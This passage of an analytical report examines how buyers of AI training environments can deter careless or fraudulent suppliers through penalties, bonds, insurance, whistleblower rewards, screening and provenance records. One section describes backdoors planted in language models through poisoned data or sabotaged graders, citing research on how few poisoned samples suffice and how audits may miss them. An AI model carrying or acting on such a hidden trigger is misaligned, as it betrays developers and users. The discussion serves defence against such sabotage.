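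The table applies the condition to the contract for 1,000 tasks with 20 audited. As before, a careless supplier is 81.5 percentage points more likely than a careful one to pay the penalty, and the buyer has a 6.8 per cent chance of catching a supplier that tampers with five tasks.

| Most the supplier can lose | Largest gain from carelessness that this deters | Largest gain from tampering that this deters |
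|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $82,000 | $7,000 |
| $400,000 | $326,000 | $27,000 |
| $1 million | $815,000 | $68,000 |
| $5 million | $4.1 million | $341,000 |

Suppose a start-up has $400,000 left after paying its staff, and its contract caps its liability at $1 million. The threat of losing that money is just enough to deter carelessness that would save it $300,000, but it deters tampering only if the bribe is below $27,000. Removing the cap would make no difference, because the start-up would run out of money before reaching it. A large supplier with the same contract could pay $5 million, but the cap limits its liability to $1 million, so it would still profit from accepting a $100,000 bribe to tamper. A buyer should therefore negotiate with large suppliers to lift the cap for deliberate misconduct, and ask small ones for some form of financial security.

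A supplier with few employees may still have substantial assets. Halluminate has nine employees and has raised $38.5 million. Its buyers should check how much of that money remains and whether they could recover any of it through a claim.

The liability rule also affects whether a supplier takes care. Suppose that $60,000 of extra checks would cut the chance of a $1 million loss from 10 to 2 per cent. The checks are worthwhile, since they prevent $80,000 of expected loss. If the supplier must pay for any loss, however careful it was, a firm with only $650,000 saves 8 per cent of that, or $52,000, by doing the checks, so it skips them. If it owes nothing once it has done the checks, it saves the full 10 per cent, or $65,000, so it does them. Shavell found that a negligence rule can in this way induce proper care from people who could not pay for the full harm. For training tasks, however,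 the rule would depend on proof that the supplier did the checks, which a supplier could falsify as Sapa did. The buyer would have to observe the checks or rerun some of them.

### Bonds, insurance and guarantees

With a *performance bond*, a third party such as an insurer promises to pay the buyer a fixed sum if the supplier fails to meet the contract, and then tries to recover the money from the supplier. A bond of $368,000 would cover the penalty for carelessness in the example, even if the supplier had no money left. If the fee were 3 per cent a year, an invented figure, the bond would cost about $11,000 a year. If the buyer instead held back $368,000 for a year, it would cost a start-up that borrows at 20 per cent about $74,000. But an issuer that doubts the start-up's finances may demand a deposit, which would remove most of the saving. And if the issuer couldn't recover its money,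 the supplier would lose little from a claim, so the bond would protect the buyer but wouldn't deter the supplier.

Liability insurance has a similar weakness. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. If a rule required $500,000 of cover, the premium would be $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, it can charge less for lower risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would then save the person $500, compared with $100 without insurance.

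If the insurer can't see how careful people are, insurance makes them less careful, because someone else pays for the harm. Paying the premium also leaves the insured with less to lose. An insurer could easily confirm that an environment supplier runs the reference solution and a do-nothing agent on every task, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a lawyer thought carefully about a rubric. Compulsory insurance might therefore improve the automatic checks and weaken the expert ones. Suppliers with few assets are also unlikely to buy enough cover voluntarily. In Shavell's earlier example, seven-tenths of the premium for the person with $30,000 would cover losses that he would never have had to pay.

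A buyer could instead refuse to deal with any supplier whose assets fall below a minimum. This excludes the firms with the least reason to be careful, but Shavell points out that it also excludes some whose work is worth more than the harm they risk. The best minimum in his model is therefore always lower than the possible harm. A minimum of $1.5 million, enough to deter the $100,000 bribe, could exclude many early-stage start-ups, including some that write excellent graders. A developer could apply the minimum only to tasks in sensitive fields, such as computer security.

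When a supplier belongs to a larger company, a guarantee from the parent gives the buyer access to the parent's assets. Sapa Profiles passed its profits up to its parent, and the American government used that link to charge the parent too. It then agreed to postpone the parent's case for three years and waive a fine of $18.6 million to $37.2 million if the subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid. An environment buyer would need to get a parent's guarantee before signing. Mercor, for example, could guarantee the work of Deeptune, the start-up it bought. An independent start-up has only investors, who are unlikely to promise more than they have already put in.

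### Exclusion, whistleblowers and prosecution

The American government has excluded Sapa Profiles from federal work since 30 September 2015, and the exclusion continued under the company's new name, Hydro Extrusion Portland. A developer's record of suppliers should likewise include former names and parent companies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that the general procurement rules allow government agencies to exclude a contractor but don't require them to, even when they have grounds. An agency can also settle the matter through an administrative agreement with the contractor, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* defines. This flexibility helps an agency that can't replace a supplier quickly, but it also gives an important supplier less reason to fear exclusion.

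Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection much more cheaply than audits. Suppose five people at a supplier know about the tampering with five tasks, and each has a 10 per cent chance of telling the buyer. The chance of detection then rises from 6.8 per cent to about 45 per cent, and the penalty needed falls from 15 times the gain to just over twice the gain. Sapa's employees reported the fraud to managers, who had reasons to ignore it. A contract for environments could require the supplier to give every contributor a way to contact the buyer directly, and forbid it from using confidentiality agreements or dismissals to prevent such contact.

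A reward would give them another reason to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, a private person who sues on the government's behalf can generally receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Fifteen per cent of Sapa's $34.6 million civil settlement would have been about $5.2 million. The law doesn't cover fraud against private AI developers, but a developer could offer its own reward, such as a fifth of any refund. To discourage false accusations, the developer should pay only for evidence it can confirm, such as a grader that accepts a wrong answer or a record of a blind solve that never took place.

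Prosecution can deter people who have no money to pay contractual penalties, because prison is still a serious threat to them. A supplier that knowingly sells invented expert work may be committing fraud. But more than six years passed between the first subpoena and Sapa's guilty plea, in a case involving rockets and missiles. Prosecutors would probably take less interest in a few hundred badly made spreadsheet tasks.

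### How much poisoned data changes a model

A malicious supplier might plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model is given a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so a larger training set gave little protection. The main backdoor only made the models produce nonsense, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

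Their experiments covered the initial training on text and later fine-tuning on examples, but not reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, so one bad grader can influence many updates. But the grader can reward only behaviour that the model tries. In an older paper, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied reinforcement learning from human preferences and had to poison roughly 5 per cent of the preference labels before a backdoor survived training.

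Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments used reinforcement learning with graders, but every environment was faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how few sabotaged tasks would be enough.

How many tasks a saboteur would need to corrupt is unknown, and it largely determines whether audits can help. If sabotage required 50 bad tasks in an order of 1,000, auditing 20 tasks would find at least one about half the time, assuming reviewers recognised 70 per cent of the bad tasks they saw. If it required 250 in an order of 50,000, auditing 500 would find at least one about 83 per cent of the time. But 70 per cent is optimistic for a fault that someone has deliberately disguised. If reviewers recognised only 10 per cent, the chance of finding a bad task in the larger order would fall from 83 to 22 per cent. If five bad tasks were enough, audits of these sizes would usually miss them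 even with good reviewers.

### Why fines do little against sabotage

A saboteur's reward comes from outside the contract, so the buyer can't limit it by changing the price or checking the supplier's costs. The sponsor of the sabotage can also cover the penalty. In the example, a supplier that stands to lose $1.5 million and has a 6.8 per cent chance of being caught faces an average loss of about $102,000. A sponsor who would have paid $100,000 could make up for that loss by offering a little over $200,000. That would be a small expense for a foreign government or a rival developer that badly wanted to influence a leading model.

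The supplier may not know about the sabotage. In 2024 and 2025 American prosecutors brought several cases over North Korean computer workers who had used false identities to get remote jobs at American companies. The workers mainly wanted to earn money for their government, but a saboteur could use the same method to join the contractors who write training tasks. An outsider could also break into a supplier's systems, as hackers did at Mercor through a shared software library.

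In such cases an honest firm would pay the penalty, while the infiltrator would lose at most a job. The penalty might still be useful if it made the firm screen its workers, but the effect is small when detection is rare. Suppose a supplier has 200 contractors, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an infiltrator. The chance of at least one infiltrator is about 18 per cent, and screening that catches half of them would reduce it to 9.5 per cent. With a $1 million penalty and a 6.8 per cent chance of detection, this screening would reduce the supplier's expected penalty by about $5,900, or $29 per contractor, which would cover little more than a basic identity check.

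A heavy penalty could also lead a firm that discovers an infiltrator to dismiss the person quietly. In the Sapa case, the government gave the company credit for co-operating with the investigation but none for voluntary disclosure, because it had not come forward in time. Hydro, which took over the business, says Sapa Profiles reported the misconduct to the government and its customers. If a contract sets lower penalties for faults the supplier reports itself, it can avoid this sort of disagreement by including a reporting deadline, such as three days after the supplier first suspects tampering.

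### Duties that make sabotage harder

If a penalty would lead the supplier to spend only $29 on screening, the developer should require more screening and pay for it. The supplier could check each contributor's identity using official documents and a live video call, and confirm that the person who does the work is the one it hired. For sensitive tasks, a second contributor chosen by the supplier could review each grader, so an infiltrator would need an accomplice or a careless reviewer. These measures delay work and intrude on contributors' privacy. The developer can limit the intrusion by having the supplier keep the documents and release them only during an investigation.

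*AI Data Security* (May 2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends tracking where training data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes to it. For an environment, a provenance record would list who wrote and edited each prompt, grader and reference solution, when, and with which AI tools. A digital signature on each version would reveal later changes. Hydro's American business spent more than $11 million on automated testing equipment to stop manual changes. An environment supplier could get similar protection much more cheaply by sending each record to the developer, or to a third party, as soon as the work is done.

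A signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed it, so a task sabotaged before signing would still have a valid signature. Provenance records are most useful once a reviewer has found a bad task. If its author wrote 40 of the 1,000 tasks in a delivery, examining those 40 at $600 each costs the developer $24,000, compared with $600,000 for the whole delivery. The developer can also withdraw the author's work from other deliveries. This search would miss tasks that an infiltrator wrote under other identities, which is another reason to verify authors' identities.

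Investigators need access to original records, not just summaries. Sapa's scans hid the coloured ink, and the missing data from 2007 left an important question unanswered. A private developer has no subpoena power before a lawsuit, so its contract must give it the right to inspect original files, system logs and payment records, and to interview contributors. OpenAI's published security terms allow reviews for one year after a contract ends. Developers reuse environments for later models, so it would be better for the right to last as long as they use the tasks.

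The 2025 guidance also advises organisations to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data contains no known compromised material. The word "known" makes this a modest promise, since an honest firm with an undiscovered infiltrator could sign it truthfully. A certificate can still help after a fraud comes to light. A supplier that signed a specific statement, such as that named experts solved these tasks without seeing the answers, can't later blame a misunderstanding about the specification. If the supplier knew the statement was false, the developer may be able to claim for fraud, and courts are often less willing to apply a liability cap to fraud claims.
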